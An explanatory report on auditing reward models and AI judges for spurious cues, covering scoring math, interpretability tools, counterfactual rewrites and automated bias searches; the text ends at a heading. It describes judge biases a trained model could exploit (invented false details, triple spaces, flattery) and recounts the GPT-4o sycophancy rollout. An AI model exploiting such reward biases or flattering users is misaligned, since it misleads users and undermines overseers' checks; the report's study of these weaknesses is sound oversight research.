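# Auditing the internals of reward models and AI judges before using them for oversight

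## What AI judges and reward models are, and what an audit looks for

An AI judge is a machine-learning model that grades the output of other AI models. Companies that build chatbots need an enormous number of grades to train a model, compare two versions of it or pick the best of several draft answers. People are too slow and too expensive to supply them all. Some developers collect human preferences and train a model, called a reward model, to imitate them with a numerical score. Others write grading instructions and give them to an existing large language model (LLM), which then serves as an LLM judge. The word "judge" on its own covers both.

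An audit checks whether a judge's verdicts depend on spurious cues before anyone relies on the judge. A spurious cue is a property that affects the verdict but should not matter for the task, such as an answer's length or whether it appears first. Auditors can look for these cues from outside, by changing an answer and seeing how the verdict changes, or from inside, by examining the numbers the judge computes to reach its verdict.

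### How a reward model learns to score

Developers train a reward model on a large set of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred. In the standard method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes, they take a language model and attach a small linear layer to its final internal state at the end of the text. This layer outputs a single number, the score, instead of a next word. Training then adjusts the whole model so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones.

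The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If answer A scores 2.1 and answer B scores 1.4, the difference is 0.7. Since e^(−0.7) is about 0.50, the model predicts that a person would pick A with probability 1/1.50, or about 0.67. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change this probability, because only the difference enters the formula. A score of 2.1 therefore means nothing by itself, and an auditor who finds that some cue adds 0.3 to a score has to compare that with the usual gap between competing answers' scores.

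Training reduces a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. In the example, the loss is about 0.40 if the person chose A and 1.10 if the person chose B. The loss doesn't depend on why the person chose that response. If longer responses won more often in the data, for good reasons or bad, then giving longer responses higher scores lowers the loss, and training will tend to produce a model that does this. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI write that "reward models can learn behaviors we do not fully understand." They name sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and superficial style preferences as examples of what models can learn from large, noisy datasets.

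Lambert describes two related designs. Outcome reward models estimate at every word or word-piece whether the final answer will be correct, and process reward models grade each step of a chain of reasoning. Both train on labels of correctness, whereas the standard reward model learns only from comparisons.

### LLM judges, and two formats for a verdict

An LLM judge works from a prompt and needs no preference training of its own. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). It contains a user's question, two answers, a list of criteria such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and a request for a short explanation followed by a letter for the winner or for a tie. It also includes an instruction to disregard three spurious cues, namely the order of the answers, their length, and the names of the assistants, but only a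 test can show whether that instruction works.

Sodhi and colleagues compare the legibility of grading rubrics and reward models. A rubric is written in ordinary language, so anyone can read and edit it, but its writers have usually checked it against only a small set of human preferences. A reward model is based on a great many human judgments but has no text to read. Even with a rubric, readers can see only what the judge's makers asked for, and the verdict may still depend on something else.

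*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives the usual definitions of the two verdict formats. In single-answer (or pointwise) scoring, the judge gives one response an absolute score. In pairwise comparison, it sees two responses to the same instruction and selects one. A reward model scores each response alone, and subtracting one score from the other gives the comparison. An LLM judge can work in either format. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the two formats on 7,000 matched pairs. On 3,662 of these, the single scores tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. When the judge saw the same pairs side by side, it gave a decision 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. Much of the information missing from the single scores had apparently been lost in rounding to a coarse scale. However, pairwise comparison introduces a cue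 that single scoring cannot have, which is the order of the answers.

### How a judge's error spreads

A biased verdict on one pair of answers does little harm, but biased verdicts become a problem when they are used for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model being trained writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the trained model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. According to Lambert, this repeats over thousands or millions of batches.

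Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to the score of any flattering answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a flattering answer then has a 55% chance of being preferred over an otherwise equal one, a bias that a person who read a handful of verdicts would not notice. Over a long training run, random errors partly cancel, but the flattery bonus doesn't because it always pushes in the same direction. Developers usually penalize the trained model for drifting too far from the original, which limits the effect of the bonus but also limits real improvements.

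Errors can also spread through training data. Lambert notes that many developers now use LLM judges to create preference data, so one judge's preferences can end up in the next generation of models. The stakes are highest in scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves. In that setting, people may be unable to catch the judge's mistakes by rereading the work.

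The best-documented real case of a reward signal going wrong comes from OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the updated model as "overly flattering or agreeable" and conceded that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. The updated model also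 validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model anyway, a decision the company later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day.

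The faulty signal here came from users' clicks, so the case is not evidence about AI judges in particular. It does show that a modestly biased reward signal can change the behaviour of a widely used product without the standard checks catching it. The case also somewhat weakens the argument for internal audits, because OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. A simple behavioural test might have been enough if passing it had been a condition of launch.

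### What there is to look at inside a judge

Nearly all current judges are transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer every token has a long vector of numbers attached to it, and these numbers are the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the vector as a shared channel: each layer reads it and adds something to it, so that at any depth

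activation = input vector + the sum of everything earlier layers have added.

Because this structure is additive, an auditor can ask how much a given component contributed. The last step is even simpler in a standard reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final vector.

Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks are the two kinds of component that add to the vector at each token's position. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, which carry information from one position to another. When an LLM judge compares two answers, information about either answer reaches the position where the judge produces its verdict through attention. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately.

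A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether an answer is longer than 300 words, from the judge's recorded activations. The judge's weights stay fixed during this training. If the probe does well on answers outside its training data, the activations contain information about that property.

A probe finds only what its maker thought to ask about. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from the other end. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts at once, so an SAE learns a large dictionary of directions in the space of activations and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the directions in use, which in the form given by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, is

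‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where a is the original vector, â its reconstruction, f the list of strengths, and λ the weight on sparsity. Each direction is a feature, and it usually gets a short label such as "apologetic tone" from a person or a language model that has looked at the texts where it is active. Joshi and colleagues warn that quite different dictionaries can do about equally well on this objective. A tidy label does not make a feature a unit of the judge's own computation.

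Probes and SAEs read activations, while the remaining tools change them as the judge runs. In steering, researchers add or subtract a multiple of a direction, such as one that tracks length, and see how the verdict changes. In ablation, they switch off a component or remove a direction to find out what depends on it. In patching, they copy activations from one run into another, for example from a run where the two answers appeared in the opposite order.

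### Three levels of evidence

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), a study of 64 judges, distinguishes three kinds of claims about a judge's internals, from weakest to strongest. Decodability means that information is present in the judge's activations, as when a probe can predict the length of an answer from them. Causal influence means that editing the information changes the verdict. Causal use means that the judge relied on the information to reach its verdict in an ordinary, unedited run.

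People who worry about biased judges care about the last of these, which cannot be inferred from decodability. A network that reads text can encode the text's length for many reasons, so a length probe might work well on a judge with no length bias. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the explicit form of this point to amnesic probing, a 2021 method in which Elazar and colleagues deleted the information a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. How well the probe performed did not necessarily match how much the task depended on the information.

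Probes can miss information a model uses, as well as detect information it doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes both cases in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the parts of the representation that stood for the objects, but patching those parts no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count there. An auditor using only a probe would have raised a false alarm about the final layer and missed the middle layers' effect on the answer.

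Causal influence is better evidence and may be enough for many practical purposes, but it does not establish that the model normally uses what was changed. Joshi and colleagues explain that a steering direction that reliably shifts the output gives the researcher a way to control it, but the direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work as well, and steering may exploit a shortcut that the model's normal computation never takes. Similarly, if changing one set of heads changes the verdict, that change is sufficient to alter the verdict, but the set may not have been necessary for the original verdict.

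Showing that a judge used length information to reach a particular verdict requires knowing what it would have decided on the same input if that information had been different and everything else the same. Joshi and colleagues think such counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, in part because testing them requires a model of what to hold fixed. They also reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because of seemingly harmless verbs such as "encodes".

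To claim that "this judge relies on length", an auditor therefore needs at least an edit to the judge's internals that changes its verdicts. Preferably, the edit also works on ordinary answers and removes a bias already measured from the judge's outputs. A probe's accuracy alone is not enough evidence for the claim.

### What looking inside would have to add

Behavioural tests are harder to improve on than the internal methods described above might suggest. If an auditor adds 200 empty words to an answer and the verdict flips, the added length caused the change. The auditor can show this by changing the input, without examining activations. Barez and colleagues rate behavioural testing as fast, scalable and suited to broad coverage, and internal analysis as demanding in both computing and researchers' time.

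Outside tests can show that a bias exists but not that there is none, and they cover only the cues somebody thought of and the inputs somebody wrote. Barez and colleagues see internal analysis as most needed for ruling out a behaviour or giving assurance beyond the inputs already tested. They also warn that its explanations are often incomplete, and that an edit to a model's internals that works in one setting may fail in another.

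An internal audit should reveal reliance on spurious cues that outside tests miss, and do so before the judge's verdicts have been used to train or approve another model. An internal method falls short of this standard if it only rediscovers a bias that swapping the order of two answers would have exposed with far less effort.

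## Listing the cues that should not matter and measuring their effect

An outside test of a judge starts from a list of requirements. Under an invariance requirement, the verdict must change by less than a set threshold when only a specified cue changes. Under a dependence requirement, the verdict must change when something relevant changes, for example when a correct answer becomes wrong. Auditors should write down both kinds before they run any tests, because almost any cue can look legitimate to someone who has just learned that the judge relies on it.

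For a reward model with score r, an invariance requirement for an answer y and its edited version y′ has the form

|r(x, y′) − r(x, y)| < ε

where x is the prompt and ε is small compared with the usual gap between competing answers. An LLM judge that only names a winner gives no score to compare, so auditors can instead limit the share of verdicts that flip. The invented list below would suit a judge that compares solutions to school mathematics problems.

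| Edit to one solution | Required effect |
|---|---|
| Swap two steps that don't depend on each other | Fewer than 2% of verdicts flip |
| Add that the writer teaches at a famous university | Fewer than 2% of verdicts flip |
| Use twice as many words for the same steps | Fewer than 2% of verdicts flip |
| Change the final result from right to wrong | The score falls in at least 95% of cases |
| Delete a step that the argument needs | The score falls in at least 90% of cases |

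A judge that always gave the same verdict would pass a test made up of only the first three rows. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven LLM judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. When an edit changed only the register, word order or formatting, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When an edit made the claim overreach, they changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time. Deleting a hedge such as "may" left the verdict unchanged in 79% of cases. The verdicts came from applying a cut-off to graded scores, so some of these edits may have shifted a judge's score without moving it across the cut-off, but a user who sees only the verdict would not see that shift.

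*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of grading rubrics (not the 2023 MT-Bench paper with a similar title), describes a similar failure on health conversations. The researchers kept the conversation and one grading criterion fixed and reversed the answer. The verdict on that criterion should have reversed in every pair, but it reversed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

Requirements can cover the grading instructions as well as the answers. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) switched safety judges from a strict policy to a lenient one, and 32% to 71% of verdicts flipped, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as they should have. Moving the policy's exceptions elsewhere in the text should have had no effect, but it flipped 6% to 9% of verdicts.

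### Cues that are partly evidence

Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. As Chen and colleagues point out, a more formal style shouldn't affect a verdict on a claim's accuracy, but it should affect a verdict on tone. The relevance of personal characteristics also depends on the task. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) cites evidence that reward models change their preferences when "I am a woman." precedes otherwise identical responses, a change that is hard to defend. It also notes that some tasks require treating groups differently. Medical advice is an obvious candidate.

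Length is the cue auditors test most often and one of the hardest to classify as relevant or irrelevant. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias, but acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that some users explicitly ask for long answers. An auditor who required zero correlation between length and score would therefore fail a judge for rewarding completeness.

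In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) use a narrower requirement, that length should make no difference when correctness stays the same. For each question in a set of school mathematics problems, they produced a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length (171 words on average) and a padded correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded, which is the familiar length bias. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, sometimes preferring the short wrong answer, apparently because their makers had selected training data to discourage verbosity.

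Their choice of requirement matters because most readers would rather have the 171-word solution than the 477-word one, so a judge of overall quality could reasonably mark the longer one down for padding. The penalty is clearly an error only when it is large enough for a wrong answer to win.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, formally define a feature as spurious if it adds no information about an answer's true quality once you know the prompt and all the other features on your list. Length, for example, can be relevant when the list leaves out completeness, because length then serves as a proxy for it. Once completeness is on the list, length can become spurious. The classification also depends on the set of answers in the audit, since length may track quality in one set but not in another.

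Some requirements fix an order instead of demanding no change. Fein and colleagues do this for hedged answers. If C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and +U marks an added expression of uncertainty, they require

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

so hedging should cost a correct answer a little and help a wrong one. All five reward models in their study broke the last part of the rule and preferred wrong answers without a hedge. Their accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained one.

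It is harder still to decide whether a judge should ignore other people's opinions. Suppose a judge grades research proposals, and one arrives with a note that an earlier reviewer rejected it. If reviewers reject 80% of bad proposals and 30% of good ones, and half of all proposals are good, the rejection lowers the chance that this one is good from 50% to about 27%. A judge whose job is to make the best possible guess should take that into account. But if the developer wants a second opinion to set beside the reviewer's, a judge that follows the note counts the reviewer's opinion twice, so its grade should be the same with or without the note. A reasonable compromise is to require this invariance wherever the judge can check the matter for itself, such as whether a proof is valid.

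Even a carefully worded requirement such as "longer, but with the same content" can turn out to be ill-defined, because careful readers apparently can't always tell whether an edit meets it. Chen and colleagues asked three people to label every edit without knowing its purpose, and decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which agreement fell below 75%. Agreement was at least 97% for changes of format, register and word order, but only 69% and 40% for the two types that added length. Early versions of these longer edits contained filler such as "as is well known", which adds a claim. After the researchers filtered out such phrases, one annotator in three still thought that a clarifying aside changed what the sentence claimed.

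### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Comparing the average score of answers that have a cue with the average of those that don't is the easiest way to measure the cue's effect, but it is misleading, as *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also have more typos, the difference in average score between positive and negative reviews combines the effects of sentiment and typos. Sentiment may then appear to affect a reward model's scores even when it doesn't.

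Counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that should differ in only one attribute, are meant to solve this problem. Auditors usually have an LLM write the second version, telling it to alter the attribute and "change *nothing* else". The main flaw is that the LLM changes other things anyway. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, which nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to rewrite.

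The Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE) corrects for unintended changes by rewriting twice. Suppose a reward model gives a friendly answer a score of 3.0. An LLM rewrites the answer in a neutral tone, and the score drops to 1.8. Tone may not explain the whole drop of 1.2, because the LLM could also have cut a vivid example. So the LLM rewrites the neutral version to make it friendly again, and this third version scores 2.3. Both rewrites would lack the example, and they differ mainly in tone, so the corrected effect of friendliness is 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5. The other 0.7, the gap between the original and its friendly rewrite, comes from whatever else the LLM changed.

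The correction rests on two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum of two parts, f for the attribute and the content that rewriting leaves alone, and g for the incidental features that rewriting may change. The difference between the two rewrites is then

[f(friendly) − f(neutral)] + [g(second rewrite) − g(first rewrite)]

The other assumption is that the LLM makes the same sorts of incidental changes in both directions. If so, the second bracket averages to zero over many answers, though it may be far from zero for any single answer. The assumption is plausible for typos but less so for length, because an LLM is likely to add claims when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one.

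Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a case where they knew the right result. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. One review scored −7.6 with its typos and −5.6 after each of its two rewrites. As the researchers added more typos, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the group comparison and the single-rewrite estimate both moved away from zero. The correction is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

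On real reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than the group comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluations. They also found that a reward model designed to fix its predecessor's length bias had improved less than it seemed to, and may have started to penalise complexity.

### Five cues, seven judges and a human baseline

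To tell whether a judge departs from human preferences, an auditor also needs people to compare the same texts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) added that comparison for five cues common in AI-written text: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness, defined as making many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. For each cue, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then used RATE's double rewrite to get one version of each answer with the cue exaggerated and one with it toned down. Four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the versions. Three people also compared each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. They were paid online workers, except for vagueness, where the researchers did the labelling themselves.

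For each cue, the study reports skew, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The human rate is therefore a better baseline for skew than 50%, since the reward models chose jargon less than half the time but still more than twice as often as people.

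Structure, by contrast, had the lowest miscalibration of the five biases, at roughly 15%, although its skew of 89.5% makes it look like the worst. People liked structured answers about as much, so favouring them counts as a bias only if judges are required to do more than match what people prefer. On sycophancy, the LLM judges chose the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, people chose it about half the time, and the reward models chose it less often than people did.

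Reward models disagreed with people most about jargon and vagueness, where miscalibration exceeded 50%, compared with an average of 39.4% over all five cues. Some of this miscalibration is noise in the human votes, as agreement among annotators ranged from 72% for length to 86% for vagueness. The vagueness result may also partly reflect another cue. In the paper's example, the vague answer is a long series of headed points and the specific answer is ordinary prose, so a judge that simply favored structure would choose the vague one.

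These results come from RATE's own procedure and still show a gap of 26 percentage points between reward models and people, so they don't support the suggestion that length bias is mainly an artefact. The average effect of length on the score may be small, but a small effect in a consistent direction is enough to decide many close comparisons.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of the biases in the data used to train all four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. On the test pairs, the presence of a cue had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that training turns slight imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences. That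 is believable for structure and jargon, but it explains less about length and vagueness, where the correlations in the training sample were close to people's preferences on the test pairs.

Retraining gives somewhat more direct evidence. The researchers took training comparisons in which neither answer showed a given cue, had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per cue. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Most of the improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness, where it fell by 22.7 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.0. The changes for length (down 3.4 points), structure (up 4.7) and sycophancy (up 3.8) can't be distinguished from zero with so few test pairs.

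The increases for structure and sycophancy are to be expected with this method. The added pairs show the cue only in losing answers, so they train the model to score it lower. A model that already rewarded lists or flattery no more than people do will then reward them too little. GPT-4o also wrote the exaggerated versions for both training and testing, using similar instructions, so the models may have partly learned to recognise its rewrites.

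Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed nearly the same, which the researchers take as a sign that overall quality did not suffer. But Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer gets 59.7% of RewardBench's pairs right, so a model that has learned to penalize length could score higher there while getting worse in other ways.

### Explaining single verdicts

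Average effects don't explain why a judge preferred one particular answer to another. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) start from a comparison that a reward model has already made. GPT-4o rewrites the preferred answer to make it worse on each of 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity, and rewrites the other answer to make it better on each. To keep the rewrites close to the originals, it first identifies the words relevant to the attribute and then concentrates its changes around them. A rewrite that reverses the model's preference is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is called a semifactual. Together they show what the preference depended on. An attribute's flip rate is the share of its rewrites that reverse the preference across many comparisons.

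The method can show that two reward models prefer the same answer for different reasons. In one example, two models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred an answer that avoided giving out private details about a phone number. Making that answer less polite or changing its assertiveness was enough to reverse the first model's preference. The second model's preference did not reverse when politeness changed, but it did when the answer handled private information differently. A benchmark would mark both models correct on this comparison, although only the second seems to have responded to the privacy risk. This is consistent with its training data, which included examples of harmful requests.

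Jiang and colleagues also found a flaw they hadn't been looking for. When GPT-4o made answers less appropriate, it often inserted the words "the hell". They collected 110 pairs in which it had done this and found that five reward models preferred the rude version between 15% and 75% of the time. The two largest models did so least often, at 15% and 30%.

Contrastive explanations are less suited to measuring effect sizes. Jiang and colleagues rewrite each answer only once, so the objection raised in the RATE paper applies. Their instructions also ask for an answer that is better or worse than its rival overall, which encourages changes beyond the attribute being tested. Whether a verdict flips also depends on how close the two answers were originally. On a dataset of long answers, the method found verdict-reversing rewrites of both answers for only a third of the comparisons.

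### What a fixed list misses

Even a long list of cues may have a large gap. *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a 2026 study of judges' internals, covers seven types of bias. Chen and colleagues note that none of them concerns how broad a claim is, although the judges in their own study missed most changes in breadth. The reward models' preference for "the hell" was discovered only because GPT-4o happened to use the phrase.

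Even with a good list of cues, an auditor who tests a judge on a fixed set of answers may be unable to tell whether a correction worked. Suppose the auditor finds a length bias, the developer tries to correct it, and the test now shows no effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this result, or any other score on the same answers, may be the same whether the bias is gone, has moved to another cue, or has been overcorrected so that the judge is worse. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. A model trained with the corrected judge writes new answers that score well with it, and these may be quite unlike the test answers.

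They also produced an example by training a small language model against a reward model and subtracting a penalty for each token it wrote. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. It is also unclear whether the retrained models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* avoid it, because the researchers tested them only on fixed pairs and RewardBench.

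The remedy Lamparth and colleagues recommend is also an outside test. An auditor trains a model against the corrected judge, or has the judge pick the best of many answers, then measures how the resulting answers have changed in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. They prove that this test can distinguish the three situations, provided the auditor tracks the cue to which the bias has moved. In their experiment the bias moved to confidence, which was one of the cues they measured.

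## Searching for biases nobody thought to list

Researchers found the reward models' preference for "the hell" by accident. Several groups have since built methods that deliberately search for unexpected biases, using little more than a judge's inputs and outputs. These methods are the baseline that internal tools have to beat.

### An evolutionary search for reward model biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, let an LLM do the guessing. They call an attribute of an answer a bias when the reward model likes it and a reference judge doesn't. Both measurements use counterfactual pairs. R(A) is the average change in reward when an answer has attribute A, and J(A) is the share of pairs in which the reference judge picks the version with A, with ties counting as half. The attribute is a bias if

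R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

The reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for people, who would be too expensive to consult about hundreds of candidates.

Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They ran a separate search on each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, because a reward model can have a preference that appears only on some kinds of prompts. In an early check, the model favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not in answers to a broad mix of prompts.

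For each topic, LLMs wrote a set of prompts and six open models answered them. Another LLM then compared several answers to the same prompt, along with their rewards, and named features that seemed to go with the scores. The researchers didn't tell it that it was looking for reward model biases, in case it just recited the well-known ones. They also inverted the scores and asked what the low-scoring answers had in common, so that the LLM would tend to name faults. After merging similar suggestions, they had up to 64 candidates per topic.

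The candidates then went through five rounds of selection. In each round, an LLM rewrote existing answers to add each attribute, and the reward model and the reference judge compared the versions. The program dropped the weakest candidates and kept those closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no rival beat on both measures. An LLM wrote four variations on each survivor for the next round. Finally, Wang and colleagues tested the remaining candidates on held-out prompts with three rewriting models, corrected for the number of candidates, and removed duplicates and anything they didn't consider undesirable.

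This left 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, for a final test on prompts the search had never used. A candidate passed if the reward model's preference for it and the reference judge's preference against it were both statistically significant with at least two of the three rewriting models. Ten passed and seven failed under this threshold, which was stricter than those of the earlier filters. An auditor who runs a search like this should also keep some prompts back for a final test.

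### Triple spaces and invented details

The most surprising discovery was that the reward model often gave a higher score to an answer with three spaces between words. None of the original answers looked like this, so the LLM that made the first guesses couldn't have seen it. One of them did contain a typo, and the search worked its way from there:

| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Share of pairs in which the reference judge preferred it |
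|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two attributes lowered the reward, so neither was a bias. The program kept them because it discards only a fixed share of the worst candidates in each round. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gain of 0.41 gives the triple-spaced version a 60% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. The preference appeared on most topics that called for conversational text.

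The other case, which involved questions about plausible events that never happened, is more worrying. The search proposed adding a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias, so they wrote their own attribute, specific but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, enough for a 93% chance of winning, but the reference judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6% of pairs. This fits what Fein and colleagues found using a fixed list of cues, that this model was one of the five that preferred confident wrong answers to hedged ones, though no list described so far in this report would have included triple spaces.

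Some of the measured preferences may arise partly because the reward model rewards any content beyond a refusal. In many of the published examples, the original answer is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with this", and the rewrite adds a sentence to it. The rewriting models were told to keep the length about the same, but adding a sentence to a five-word answer makes it much longer. The test of invented details was somewhat better protected from this problem because its instructions also said not to change whether the answer refused.

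### What the search can miss

To test whether the search overlooks biases, Wang and colleagues planted some. They used one reward model in both roles and chose three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. When an answer had the planted attribute, they added a fixed amount to its score in the first role and subtracted the same amount in the second. They also added random noise to both scores, to imitate everything else that affects a reward. They then checked whether the LLM's first guesses included the planted attribute.

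The LLM often found the planted bias, even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. Its success depended more on how many of the sampled answers had the attribute. It did best when a fair number had it and a fair number didn't, and poorly when the attribute was very rare or nearly universal.

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive bias. That seems fair for familiar biases, but the planted attributes were among the best known in the field. An LLM that names "Sure" when the scores contain almost no trace of it may be relying on what it has read about chatbots. The test also covered only the first guesses, with ten trials per condition, so it doesn't measure how often later rounds find something as odd as triple spaces. A five-round search did better than shallower searches that also tried 320 candidates, but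 the researchers ran each version only once.

They studied only one family of reward models, and they note that a bias in a reward model may never reach the model trained with it. For example, a language model that never writes triple spaces can't be rewarded for them. A bias toward invented details is a more realistic danger because language models already produce them.

### Searches aimed at LLM judges

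An LLM judge can explain its verdicts, which gives researchers more evidence when they search for unknown biases. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) began with seven known biases and had a large LLM rewrite the worse answer in each pair to show one of them. When the judge preferred the rewritten answer, they asked it to explain its choice and then to elaborate on the explanation. The large LLM searched these explanations for possible new biases. To test each new bias, the large LLM rewrote the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark whose questions have objectively correct answers, to show that bias, and the researchers checked whether the judge made more mistakes.

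Lai and colleagues reported between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models, including a preference for novel-sounding information. On average, these biases raised the judges' error rate by 6.9 percentage points. Where correct answers exist, they are a better reference than another judge's opinion. But the study counted a bias as confirmed if the error rate rose at all, and it measured the rise on the same questions used to select the biases, so both the bias counts and the average increase are probably too high. The judge with 48 biases had an error rate of 48.6% on the unaltered answers, which is close to chance, so small random changes could easily have looked like biases.

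A judge's explanations can also omit factors that affected its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for biases that models don't mention in their written reasoning. They had an LLM propose attributes that might cause bias, then tested each one by varying it in increasingly large samples of job, loan and university applications. Across seven LLMs, they found known biases about gender and race, as well as others about Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing. A search based on the judge's explanations could miss such biases.

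Other searches look for patterns in existing verdicts without rewriting anything. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on more than 27,000 pairs of answers, represented as embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. These SAEs describe the answers, not the judge's own activations. The features they found were easier to interpret than those from alternative methods and predicted three LLMs' verdicts about as well.

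*UNMASK* (2026) applied a similar idea to RewardBench 2 but didn't test any judges. In the safety questions, apologetic refusal language predicted the benchmark's label with perfect precision. A judge could therefore earn credit on those questions by looking for an apology, and its benchmark score wouldn't show that it had done so.

### A rubric that imitates the reward model

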